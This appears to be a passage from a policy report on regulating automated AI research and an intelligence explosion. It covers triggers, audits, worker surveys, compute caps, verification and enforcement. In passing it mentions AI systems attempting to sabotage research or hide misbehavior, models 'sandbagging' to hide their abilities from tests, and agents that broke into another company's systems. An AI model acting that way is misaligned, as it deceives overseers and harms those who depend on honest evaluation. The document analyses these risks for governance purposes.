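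Changes in how a company spends its money and computing power would show how it was using its AI. If a company employs fewer researchers each quarter while using more of its chips to run AI systems internally, AI has probably taken over some of the researchers' work. This evidence would come later than test scores, but a company would find it harder to explain away.

A list of what AI systems may do without human approval could be especially useful. For example, a company might let its agents run small experiments freely but require a person to approve every large training run. If the company later dropped that requirement, officials would see from the list that people had given up an important decision, even if no test score had changed.

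Companies could also count the times their AI systems tried to sabotage research or hide misbehavior. The count could rise because the systems had become less trustworthy or because the company had become better at catching them. Results from oversight red-teaming, which measures how well a company catches sabotage, would help officials interpret an increase.

For confidential reports to governments, they recommend starting with four indicators:

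- AI's role in high-stakes research decisions
- Attempts by AI systems to subvert research
- How the company divides its computing power among research activities
- The share of research spending that goes to computing power

AI companies already publish some figures voluntarily, but they can publicize results that attract customers and recruits and omit those that might alarm regulators. Standard reports would let officials compare companies and notice when one stopped reporting a figure.

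### How a trigger works

Before an indicator can trigger action, a government has to choose a threshold, choose the measure that follows, and give someone the authority to decide that a company has reached the threshold. The leaders' call proposes an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed," but does not specify any thresholds.

The wording of a threshold can determine whether a company has crossed it. Suppose a law required outside approval once AI did half of a company's research. Anthropic's figure of 26% for August 2026 covers only the work that Claude led. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Anthropic would therefore have been far above the threshold if "did" meant "collaborated on," but far below it if "did" meant "led."

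Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which the company can meet by either observing the acceleration or expecting it. In an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Five days earlier, METR had published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

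A trigger that takes expected progress into account can go off earlier than one that requires observed progress. In the 17-month case, a government that waited to observe a doubling of today's pace would wait about nine and a half months. It would then have only seven and a half months before progress reached ten times today's pace, and a response as slow as the one in 2026 would take most of that time.

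But expectations are easier to dispute. Anthropic wrote its own threshold, judged for itself that it had met it, and continued its research. A competitor with the same evidence could have decided that it had not met a similar threshold. A government trigger would therefore need an outside body with access to the company's data, and a rule for cases where the two disagreed.

Some researchers doubt that any precise threshold would work. *Comprehension Audits* cites interviews with 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. One objected that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger of an intelligence explosion. A company could, for example, keep AI's share of its code just below a limit while letting AI make more of the important decisions. Using several indicators would make such evasion harder but the rule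 more complicated.

*Comprehension Audits* proposes a trigger based on whether people understand the research, rather than on measurements of its speed. Auditors would choose a recent piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI, as a student defends a thesis. If nobody on the team understood an important part, work on that piece and any release that depended on it would stop until someone did. After repeated failures, the team would lose permission to release anything and would have to withdraw earlier releases.

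This rule is unusually clear about what happens next, and it would become stricter in practice as AI produced more work than people could follow. But a company could pass the audits and still advance dangerously fast, as long as its staff kept up with the AI's work.

### The case for waiting

People who favor waiting argue that rules written too early tend to address the wrong problem. The rules Kwon and Casper studied offer some support for this. Legislators in 2025 often tied their rules to a product's release, but the most alarming incident of 2026 happened before a release. American banking regulators deliberately waited on generative AI and AI agents, leaving both out of their 2026 revision of guidance on the models banks use because the technologies were new and changing quickly.

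Incidents also give governments better information about what to regulate. The Accord asks companies to make sure their models do not hack into or access systems in unintended ways, and Mascellino links this wording to the year's incidents. A drafter in 2025 might not have thought to include it. Governments can also respond to clear warnings, as the first joint statement by national leaders came only two months after OpenAI's disclosure.

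But an incident can push governments to act hastily. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that rapid AI progress could lead to restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce. Sanders and Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence six weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, and apparently rewrote its main definition in the 20 days before they introduced it. If legislators settled such definitions earlier, they would have less to improvise during a crisis.

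The risk of choosing the wrong target is also smaller for some measures than for others. California and New York included internal use in their laws, although imperfectly. Legislators could improve those laws with a short amendment defining "extensively", which would take much less time than creating a reporting system from scratch.

An intelligence explosion might not produce a clear incident. Governments learned of the July break-in quickly because the agents had attacked another company, which noticed and announced it. If AI progress inside a company went from two to four times its old pace, no outsider would be attacked and nobody would have to announce the change. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could only roughly estimate the company's speed-up. A government without that access would know even less, and might wait for evidence it had no way to get.

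Waiting is hardest to defend for reporting duties and audits, because a government would use them to find out that it had waited too long. It is easier to defend for limits on research, since the right level may depend on evidence nobody has yet. Legislators could create the power to impose such limits now and let an expert agency set the threshold later. They would still have to decide in advance how quickly the agency must act and who could overrule it.

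## What would people lose if automation were banned?

Restricting automation before an intelligence explosion is certain can take away benefits that people already get from it or delay ones they hope for. Today's machines and AI can relieve people of much tedious or dangerous work. New medicines and other scientific advances may need better AI. The three bans would affect these benefits very differently.

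### Which work people want to hand over

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 computer-based tasks from their own jobs. The workers considered how much they enjoyed a task and whether automating it might threaten their job, then rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted AI to do it for them. The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of the tasks.

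When workers gave a rating of 3 or more, their most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work, which they chose in 69% of cases. In 47% of cases they said the task was repetitive, and in about a quarter that it was stressful. Some of the highest and lowest ratings show what they had in mind:

| Task | Average wish for automation (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Tax preparers: scheduling appointments with clients | 5.00 |
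| Payroll clerks: recording corrections to pay | 4.60 |
| Data entry workers: keeping logs of completed work | 4.25 |
| Accountants: preparing and analyzing financial records | 1.75 |
| Editors: writing articles and newsletters | 1.60 |
| Travel clerks: tracing customers' lost baggage | 1.50 |

These averages are rough, because only about eight people rated each task. People who do the same task also disagree. After Shao and colleagues accounted for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, differences between tasks explained only about 5% of the remaining variation in the ratings. A law that reserved a task for people would therefore please some of those who do it and disappoint others.

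People are more eager to give up work that seems pointless. Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026), in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, asked 202 workers about 171 tasks, including whether anything important would change if they stopped doing them. When a task scored one standard deviation higher for pointlessness, workers' desire to automate it was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale. They also thought AI would need less help from them with such tasks. One nurse found interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful but recording patients' vital signs less meaningful. A task that feels pointless can still matter, however, as when a doctor needs those records.

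Few people want to give up all control to AI. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults between April and July 2026. Only 11.1% of answers about workplace tasks favored letting AI do the entire task. When asked about tasks in all areas of life, people often wanted AI to do most of the work but leave the final decision to them. One participant wanted AI to find suitable appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment."

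People might want to automate more if AI became more reliable. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, trust in the AI was strongly associated with wanting more automation, while worry about a less fulfilling life was much more weakly associated with wanting less. But all the participants had used AI before and most viewed it favorably, so the general public may want less automation than they did.

AI may not take over the tasks people most want to lose. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the tasks AI is most likely to affect are more often ones that workers associate with creativity, happiness and freedom. The differences in happiness and freedom appeared in the workers' own ratings, but the difference in creativity appeared only in ratings that a language model produced to extend the survey to about 10,000 tasks. Ranjit and colleagues counted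 a task as affected if AI could do it or greatly speed it up, which does not mean employers will take it away from workers.

Businesses don't automatically focus on automating drudgery. When Shao and colleagues matched start-ups to the tasks their products could help with, 41% of the matches involved tasks that workers had relatively little desire to automate. Keeping automation legal makes it possible to relieve workers of drudgery, but companies still have to build the tools to do it.

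### Safer work, but not always better work

Industrial robots provide a longer record than AI of how automation changes work. Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Industrial robots, Workers’ safety, and health* that a one-standard-deviation increase in an American area's exposure to robots prevented about 1.2 workplace injuries a year for every 100 workers. In a workforce of 1,000, that would be about 12 fewer injuries a year. Some of this decline may have come from the loss of dangerous jobs, but people still avoided those injuries.

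The German part of the study followed individual workers over time. The same relative increase in exposure to robots made their jobs 4% less physically demanding and reduced disability by 5%. Gihleb and colleagues found no significant effect on these workers' mental health or job satisfaction.

However, work can become safer and less rewarding at the same time. In *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination*, Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev (2023) studied 14 industries in 20 European countries from 2005 to 2021 and found that robots reduced both workers' autonomy and the meaning they found in their work. Their Brookings summary, *robots make your work less meaningful*, defines meaningful work as work that people see as socially valuable, significant or purposeful. A packer who used to set their own pace might find the job less meaningful when they have to keep up with a machine.

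Doubling the use of robots had a small average effect, reducing meaning by 0.9% and autonomy by about 1%. But some industries have far more than a doubling ahead of them. HCAMag's *Robots reduce meaningfulness, autonomy* reports an estimate that if food and drink manufacturers used as many robots as carmakers do, meaning would fall by up to 6.8% and autonomy by 7.5%.

A ban on automating factory work would preserve some of that autonomy but leave people in more physically demanding and dangerous jobs. The two bans aimed at AI developers would leave existing welding robots in place.

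### Does dull work disappear or turn into checking?

In June 2025, a software company's chief technology officer set its engineers a goal of doubling their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to code.

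By April 2026, active developers were each submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Researchers estimate that developers' own use of AI accounts for an increase of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, so the researchers could not tell how much of it AI had caused.

AI contributed to about 90% of the pull requests by the end, but routine maintenance changes, such as updating software components, writing tests and cleaning up old code, still increased about as fast as output overall. Developers were responsible for more of this code, although they probably typed much less of it themselves.

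Somebody also had to check the extra code. The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The typical reviewer continued to comment on about three a month and approved about twice as many others without comment. The company then handed much of the checking to AI as well. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

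Developers also worked somewhat more. They were active on about one extra day a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. The company had asked for twice as much work, so better tools did not bring much relief. They might have brought more if the company had kept its targets the same and let people go home earlier.

He and colleagues did not measure whether developers enjoyed their work more. Some people would rather review code than write routine tests, while others would find reviewing duller. Code quality did not suddenly collapse, since developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, but that measure could miss problems that take longer to appear. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually enthusiastic about AI.

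Open-source AI projects give weaker evidence that people check AI's work less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examines projects from 224 organizations, where people reviewed about 80% of changes with no detectable AI involvement. The review rate for changes involving AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may be responsible for most of it.

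Under a ban on research automation, AI companies could still use AI under human supervision, so people would have to check its work. If supervisors approved most of it without comment, as many reviewers at the software company did, the ban would give researchers more tedious work without giving them much more control.

### Which ban would cost which benefit

The table compares the three bans with targeted precautions, assuming that governments could enforce all of them.

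| Measure | Effect on an intelligence explosion | Routine work that today's AI can do | Benefits that need better AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research-automation ban | Largely removes the feedback loop | People keep the relief | Arrive later, perhaps by years |
| Superintelligence ban | Limits how far AI can advance, but allows acceleration below the limit | People keep the relief under a narrow definition and could lose some under a broad one | Unavailable if they need superintelligence; otherwise possible |
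| Workplace-automation ban | Almost none | People lose the relief in the jobs it covers | Mostly unaffected outside those jobs |
| Targeted precautions | Little from reporting alone; more from speed limits and halts | People keep the relief | Short delays, or longer ones if a limit or halt takes effect |

Suppose a clerk processes 1,200 invoices a month and spends five minutes on each, typing in the figures and matching them to orders. That takes 100 hours. If an AI tool could handle all but 120 invoices, which contain discrepancies that take the clerk ten minutes each to resolve, the clerk would spend 20 hours a month on invoices and have 80 hours for other things.

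Many clerks would probably welcome AI tools that did much of their work. In Shao and colleagues' survey, bookkeeping and accounting clerks most often wanted only limited involvement in their tasks once AI could help. AI experts thought the technology of early 2025 could already do most of those tasks without human involvement.

Under a research-automation ban, the clerk would keep the tool and the 80 hours, because processing invoices is not AI research. Human researchers could still improve the tool, but a version that could contact suppliers and settle the other 120 invoices would probably take longer to arrive. Until then, the clerk would have to keep resolving those invoices.

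The clerk might lose nothing under a narrow superintelligence ban. Settling an argument over an invoice does not require superintelligence, so developers could legally build the better version too. The clerk could lose much more under a ban as broad as the Sanders and Casar bill. If the invoice tool relied on a general-purpose model that could also automate AI research, the tool's supplier might have to withdraw it. The clerk would then go back to typing until someone adapted a less capable model, which should be possible for a task this simple.

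A workplace-automation ban that covered invoices would take away a tool that is already available and return all 100 hours of work to the clerk. It would barely lower the risk of an intelligence explosion, because AI companies could still automate their own research. The clerk's main benefit would be a more secure job.

Targeted precautions would require nothing of the clerk or the employer. If auditors had to examine each new model before the developer used it, the better version of the tool might arrive some weeks later. If a trigger halted automated research, the delay could be much longer, but the clerk could keep using the existing tool.

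A government that wanted to prevent an intelligence explosion without making office work more tedious would therefore have little reason to restrict the invoice tool, since it could restrict what happens inside AI companies instead. AI researchers would lose the most relief under a research-automation ban, because they would have to do or supervise work that agents could otherwise do for them.

### Medicines and other benefits that need better AI

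Chan and colleagues expect that even at its current pace of progress, AI would eventually help deliver the medical cures that an explosion could bring sooner. They expect the same of more speculative technologies, such as machines that build materials atom by atom. If they are right, preventing an explosion would mostly delay these benefits rather than rule them out, though the cures would come too late for patients who died in the meantime.

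In the growth model's accelerating case, nine doublings of software quality take about 17 months. They would take about 40 months if a research-automation ban kept progress at today's steady pace. By this rough estimate, the ban would delay a technology that needed software that good by about two years. The delay would be longer for technologies that needed still better AI, because progress without the ban would keep accelerating until it reached some limit.

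A ban on even supervised help from AI could slow progress below today's pace, which already depends on such help. If AI had made all developers' progress about 1.8 times as fast, as METR's central estimates imply for Anthropic, the ban could stretch the 40 months to about six years. Such a ban would go well beyond forbidding AI to do research by itself.

Once AI was good enough to design a new medicine, patients would still have to wait for laboratory work and clinical trials. If those took another eight years, the drug would arrive after about nine and a half years with the acceleration and about eleven and a half at today's steady pace. The ban would therefore make the wait about a fifth longer. A government could make up for the entire delay by finding a safe way to shorten the trials by two years.

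Patients would lose less from slower AI progress where the main obstacles to a new treatment are experiments, specialized materials and regulation, but more if better AI could predict the results of experiments well enough to replace many of them.

Medical research does not always need more capable general-purpose AI. Hospitals and drug companies could use existing AI more widely, and under a ban on automating research, human researchers could still build specialized systems for designing proteins or reading scans. A ban would most threaten the benefits that depend on AI becoming much better at science in general. Nobody has a reliable list of those benefits, so estimates of how many cures a ban would delay are largely guesses.

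Targeted precautions could reduce the loss by restricting some uses of AI more than others. A speed limit on automated AI research need not restrict a laboratory using an approved model to look for a malaria drug, although it might have to wait for a better model. Governments could also set aside computing power for beneficial research, as Chan and colleagues suggest.

### Relief from work can cost someone the wage

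Someone who loses a job to AI doesn't benefit from being relieved of the job's repetitive tasks. Suppose an employer has two clerks who process invoices, each working 160 hours a month. An AI tool saves each clerk 80 of those hours, which together equal one full-time job. The employer could give both clerks more interesting work, or dismiss one and have the other do all the remaining tasks.

Surveys about unwanted tasks don't settle this objection. Shao and colleagues asked workers to think about job security, but then asked whether they wanted AI to do one task "for you," which suggests that they would still be employed. A clerk could want a machine to do the typing and still oppose buying it if it would put them out of work. Workers who worried more about losing their jobs tended to want less automation, though the relationship was fairly weak.

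Evidence from industrial robots shows that the objection to automation is serious. Brookings cites estimates that each robot could displace 3.4 workers in six European countries and 6.2 in the United States, though other industries may have created jobs in return. Gihleb and colleagues found that the American areas where robots reduced injuries also had more deaths related to drugs and alcohol and more mental health problems.

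Gihleb and colleagues found no such harm to mental health in Germany. The American figures describe whole areas, including people who had lost their jobs, while the German figures come from tracking individual workers. The different results could reflect these methods, German policies that protected workers better, or both.

A workplace-automation ban protects the second clerk's wage by making both clerks keep doing the tedious work. Employers and unions could instead agree to share the time the tool saves. For example, both clerks could move to a four-day week on full pay. Together they would work 64 fewer hours, and the employer would still gain 96 hours for other tasks. An employer with no other tasks for them would have less reason to agree, since it could save more by dismissing one of them.

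The objection about wages does not apply to medical advances in the same way, because patients can benefit from a new medicine whether or not they have a job. The objection also gives workers a reason to look more favorably on a research-automation ban. Such a ban would not protect the second clerk from today's invoice tool, but it could give both clerks more time before AI can do the rest of their work.

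## Can a ban be defined and enforced?

A ban on automating AI research needs wording that clearly allows other automation, such as a clerk's invoice tool. It would lower the risk of an intelligence explosion only if inspectors could tell when a developer broke it. Bans on workplace automation are often easier to enforce because anyone can see whether a truck has a driver or a gas station has an attendant. AI research is done on general-purpose computers, so lawmakers have to choose which feature of the research to forbid.

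### Three ways to draw the line

A ban could forbid a capability, an activity, or the use of compute above a set limit. The table shows how each rule would apply to three systems.

| Rule | Coding assistant whose work a programmer reviews | Agent that runs AI experiments overnight | System that designs and trains its successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI able to do AI research by itself | Illegal if the underlying model has that ability | Illegal | Illegal, if tests reveal the ability |
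| No AI research without human supervision | Legal | Illegal, even if the experiments are harmless | Illegal, unless people approve the steps |
| No training above a compute limit | Legal to use, but a better version may be too large to train | Legal if each experiment is small | Legal until a successor needs too much compute |

A capability rule can stop a dangerous system before anyone puts it to work. But it can outlaw ordinary tools, as critics say the Sanders and Casar definition would, and it relies on tests. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists "sandbagging," in which a model hides its abilities, among the open problems of testing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) adds that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities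 will appear. A developer might therefore learn only after training a model that it is illegal.

A rule about activity would still allow the coding assistant, but its effect depends on how it defines "supervision." If a person only had to approve every experiment, a researcher could approve 500 of an agent's proposals with one click. A stricter law could limit how many experiments one person may approve, or require the reviewer to explain them to an auditor. A loosely worded ban could also be too broad. For example, it would prohibit a university's agent from working overnight to tune a program that counts birds in photographs.

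Compute is the easiest of the three to measure. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, have drafted a treaty that would prohibit training any model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Training runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The treaty would also prohibit keeping more than 16 H100s (a widely used AI chip), or their equivalent, outside monitored data centers. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each carried out 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they would take about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴.

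These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, two models that anyone can download, each took four to five times as much computation to train as the treaty would allow. People could keep using both, but nobody could train another model on that scale.

Even so, the limits would not cover the overnight agent. In 12 hours, 16 chips would do less than 3% of the computation needed to reach the lower limit, but that is enough to test small ideas. The limits would also weaken with time, because better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by about a factor of three each year. To give the same protection, the allowance of 16 chips would have to shrink to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. A single discovery can speed this up. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer design cut the computation needed by a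 factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress.

For this reason, their treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, whether people or AI systems did it. They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea." A ban on automating research would interfere less with science, but human researchers would keep finding better methods, so any compute limit would still become less effective each year.

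### What inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a model came from the computation its developer declared, that the model and its data comply with the rules, that the declared work accounts for everything a known data center did, and that nobody is hiding another data center. Verification fails if a violator can defeat any one of these checks.

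Harack and colleagues describe a way to check a country's claim about how it used a data center, for example that the center spent the week answering customers' questions. Devices on the network cables turn all the data into short codes, which don't reveal the data but would change if the data were changed. Inspectors can later ask for the data behind some of the codes. The country sends it to a neutral data center that both sides built and guard together, where computers confirm that the data matches the codes and test whether the work followed the rules. The inspectors see only the result.

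Baker and colleagues identify six sources of evidence that could support one another:

| Method | What it could reveal | Main weakness | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Which code and models a chip ran | A rival may have tampered with the chip | Some exist; new ones would take years to spread |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Both sides have to trust the device | Perhaps months to build, but hard to secure |
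| Power meters and other sensors | How much computing took place | Small violations fall within the margin of error | Needs more research |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden sites and false declarations | A few loyal people can keep a secret | Soon |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | People can lie | Soon |
| Intelligence agencies | Secret projects and purchases | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence | Now |

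Harack and colleagues concluded in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on computing in data centers but could do so after five years of serious effort. They think developers could build and install verification devices outside the chips in as little as several months. Baker and colleagues expect cheats to find ways around such devices until researchers solve a long list of problems, such as detecting data designed to fool inspectors. A government that imposed a ban next year would therefore depend heavily on whistleblowers, interviews and spies.

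Researchers made progress in 2026, though mostly through designs and small trials. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that would record codes for all the information entering and leaving a data center. The device is still a schematic design. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) presents a statistical test that catches most long, disguised training runs within a day.

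Some teams are also building hardware. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the engineering firm's own pilot on a single rack of chips. It also describes a testbed at the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the tools and publishes the results, including the failures. Amodo sells this kind of work, so it has an incentive to be optimistic, but publishing failures makes the testbed more credible. Frontier developers use many thousands of chips, so a successful trial on one rack would be only limited evidence that the tools work at that scale. The think tank IFP has recommended that American government and industry set up a consortium to build a fully verifiable data center.

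### Why research is harder to check than compute

To enforce a cap on compute, inspectors need to find chips and estimate how much computation they did. A ban on automating research would also require inspectors to know what the computation was for. Power use might show that a data center was running AI models instead of training new ones, but not whether an agent was repairing a hospital's software or improving a training method.

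Inspectors could tell these agents apart by reading what they write. One option in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) is software that checks for forbidden research in every instruction to an AI system, every tool it uses and every answer it gives. This would expose far more private information than counting chips would. A government could limit the screening to AI companies' internal systems, but a company might then run its research agents through an ordinary customer account.

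A violator could also do the research in a small secret data center and use the results in a large, declared training run. Inspectors might notice an unfamiliar method in the declared run, so Scher and colleagues would allow only approved methods in monitored training. If the training were secret too, inspectors would see neither step.

Even a small secret project could matter. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's hardware could support millions of automated researchers. If so, a hidden cluster a thousandth of the size could support thousands. They would have few chips left for experiments, though, which would slow them down considerably.

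Scher and colleagues hope to enforce their research restrictions partly by interviewing researchers, because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Automation weakens this approach, because a secret project that used AI systems to do its research would employ fewer people who could reveal it.

A ban on automating AI research would be easiest to enforce against a few large developers. The law could require them to keep a record of every AI agent that works on their training code and to show the record to inspectors. Whistleblowers could report agents that a company left out. These measures would miss small secret projects but cover the companies where an intelligence explosion is most likely to start.

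### What one country's ban could achieve

Neither the United States nor China signed the leaders' call that the President of Finland published, which proposes an international institution that could "enable verification." But in September 2026 the two countries held what *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls their first AI dialogue, even though President Trump publicly rejects AI guardrails. Days earlier, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown* (Forlini, 2026) reported that experts considered a slowdown agreement between Trump and President Xi Jinping unlikely.

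Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Governments and companies took roughly that long to produce voluntary standards after the Hugging Face break-in. If China paused too but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, developers in other countries would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Open models weaken a national ban further, because people in a country with a ban could download a foreign model and let it do research on their own chips. Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The lag may be longer, because *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

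These estimates measure only how soon others would reach the present frontier. Moving beyond it could take them longer without American models to copy. A national ban could also prevent an accident at a domestic company, whatever happened abroad. But a government that expected a foreign company to build the same system within the year would have little reason to give up its lead.

Scher and colleagues therefore want the United States and China to lead a coalition that most other countries would join. Members would restrict chip exports to non-members and could impose sanctions on violators. If these measures failed, members could use other means to disrupt a dangerous project. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist.

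### Two earlier bans

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and countries have ended nearly all production of these chemicals. This was possible because a few companies made most of the CFCs and could sell substitutes instead, members restricted trade with countries outside the treaty, and rich members helped poorer ones with the costs.

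Outsiders can also check compliance by measuring the gases in the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its weapons program, partly through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian enterprise. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989.

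A compute cap has more in common with the Montreal Protocol. A few companies make the leading AI chips, large data centers are hard to hide, and members could refuse to sell chips to countries that did not join. However, AI companies have no equally profitable substitute to sell, so they would have more reason to resist than CFC producers did.

A ban on research is closer to the Biological Weapons Convention, because people can hide forbidden work among legal work that uses the same staff and equipment. Pasechnik's defection shows how valuable an insider can be, but it came 14 years after the convention took effect. Even the rise in CFC-11 went unreported for about six years. An intelligence explosion could be over in far less time, so an AI treaty would need inspections from its first day.

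### Who controls the power to halt

Suppose a law lets officials halt any AI research they consider unsafe. Two companies run similar projects, and officials halt only one for three months. Leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the halt could decide which company leads the industry. If the law did not define "unsafe," the halted company would find it hard to prove favoritism.

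According to Fortune (2026), the Trump administration spent two months in mid-2026 using existing powers to restrict frontier AI systems and selectively allow their release, "with few rules or transparency." Export controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models out of use for several weeks. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot rule out that officials wanted to help a competitor, though these events do not show that they did.

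Verification tools could make this kind of abuse easier. Engineers could design a chip that proves it ran approved work and blocks all other work. Whoever controlled the list of approved work could then shut down a competitor or a political opponent. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to agree before anyone uses this power. They would also limit verification to very large amounts of computing, which would exempt most businesses and universities.

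An international ban would not automatically solve this problem. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, the United States and China would initially run the governing council, giving two governments great power over everyone else's research. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This reply is strong if someone is about to build a superintelligence that obeys its owners, but weaker if superintelligence is far off, because officials could abuse their powers in the meantime.

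### Targeted precautions have similar problems

A speed limit requires a way to measure capability, and a trigger requires a definition of automated research. A company could lie in its reports about how it uses its chips, and inspectors would need many of the same tools to catch it as under a ban. An American speed limit would not bind Chinese developers. A standby power to halt research gives officials the same opportunity to favor one company as a ban does, even if they rarely use that power.

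Voluntary precautions are even harder to enforce. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral promised shutdown mechanisms when they signed the Paris Call, but the French safety group CeSIA objected that the declaration lacks effective enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

Mistakes usually do less harm under a targeted measure. If a law accidentally covers a coding assistant, the developer has to fill in a form if the law requires reporting, but programmers lose the assistant if it is a ban. Governments can also start collecting reports before the technical tools are ready and use what they learn to write better definitions.

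Better verification could eventually narrow some restrictions. In 2025, the United States controlled exports of advanced AI chips to more than a dozen countries, and these controls also affected harmless uses. Baker and colleagues suggest that if inspectors could check how buyers used the chips, the government could allow more sales and restrict only the uses it considered dangerous.

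## Weighing lower risk against delayed benefits

A government can compare policies for dealing with an intelligence explosion even though nobody can say precisely how likely one is. It first needs to estimate how much harm each policy would prevent and what people would give up in return. It can then work out how likely an explosion would have to be for each policy to be worthwhile, and consider whether the real odds could plausibly be that high.

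### The precautionary principle

Some people would rely on the precautionary principle instead of weighing lower risk against delayed benefits. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes weak and strong versions of it. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that scientific uncertainty did not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A 1998 conference at Wingspread went further and called for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment. The strongest versions also place the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk.

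The Rio Declaration's version of the precautionary principle would support reporting duties and audits at AI companies before anyone knows whether an intelligence explosion is coming. A strong version could forbid automated AI research until developers proved it safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle is "literally paralyzing" because every option carries risks, including doing nothing. A ban on automated research might leave people to die of diseases that faster research would have cured, or let a less careful country take the lead. A government that applied the principle consistently could therefore neither impose the ban nor reject it. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), Sunstein calls the weak versions sensible.

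Supporters of a ban can reply that human extinction is far worse than a late cure. Sunstein accepts part of this argument. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he defends special precautions against worst-case outcomes, partly because people sometimes underestimate very large losses and politicians put off measures whose burdens come long before their benefits. For irreversible harms that regulators do not yet understand well, he recommends in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that they buy an "option" by giving something up now to be able to prevent the harm later, but they still have to decide how much to give up.

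### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an intelligence explosion that governments handled badly would do 100 units of harm. Preparation would prevent 20% of that harm but do 0.2 units of harm itself. A ban would prevent 60% but do 5 units of harm, mostly by delaying benefits. Either policy would do its own harm whether or not an explosion would have happened.

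At a 1% chance of an explosion, preparation prevents 0.2 units of harm on average (1% of 20), which equals the loss it causes. It is worthwhile at any higher chance. The ban would prevent 40 more units of harm than preparation if an explosion happened, but it would cause 4.8 more units of loss, so it is better than preparation only when the chance is above 12% (4.8 divided by 40).

If preparation removed only 2% of the harm, it would pay only above 10%, while the ban would already pay above about 8%. Preparation would then never be the best choice. The table adds the cost of each policy to the average harm that remains:

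| Chance of an explosion | No policy | Preparation that removes 20% | Preparation that removes 2% | Ban that removes 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 5.2 |
| 5% | 5.0 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 7.0 |
| 10% | 10.0 | 8.2 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| 20% | 20.0 | 16.2 | 19.8 | 13.0 |

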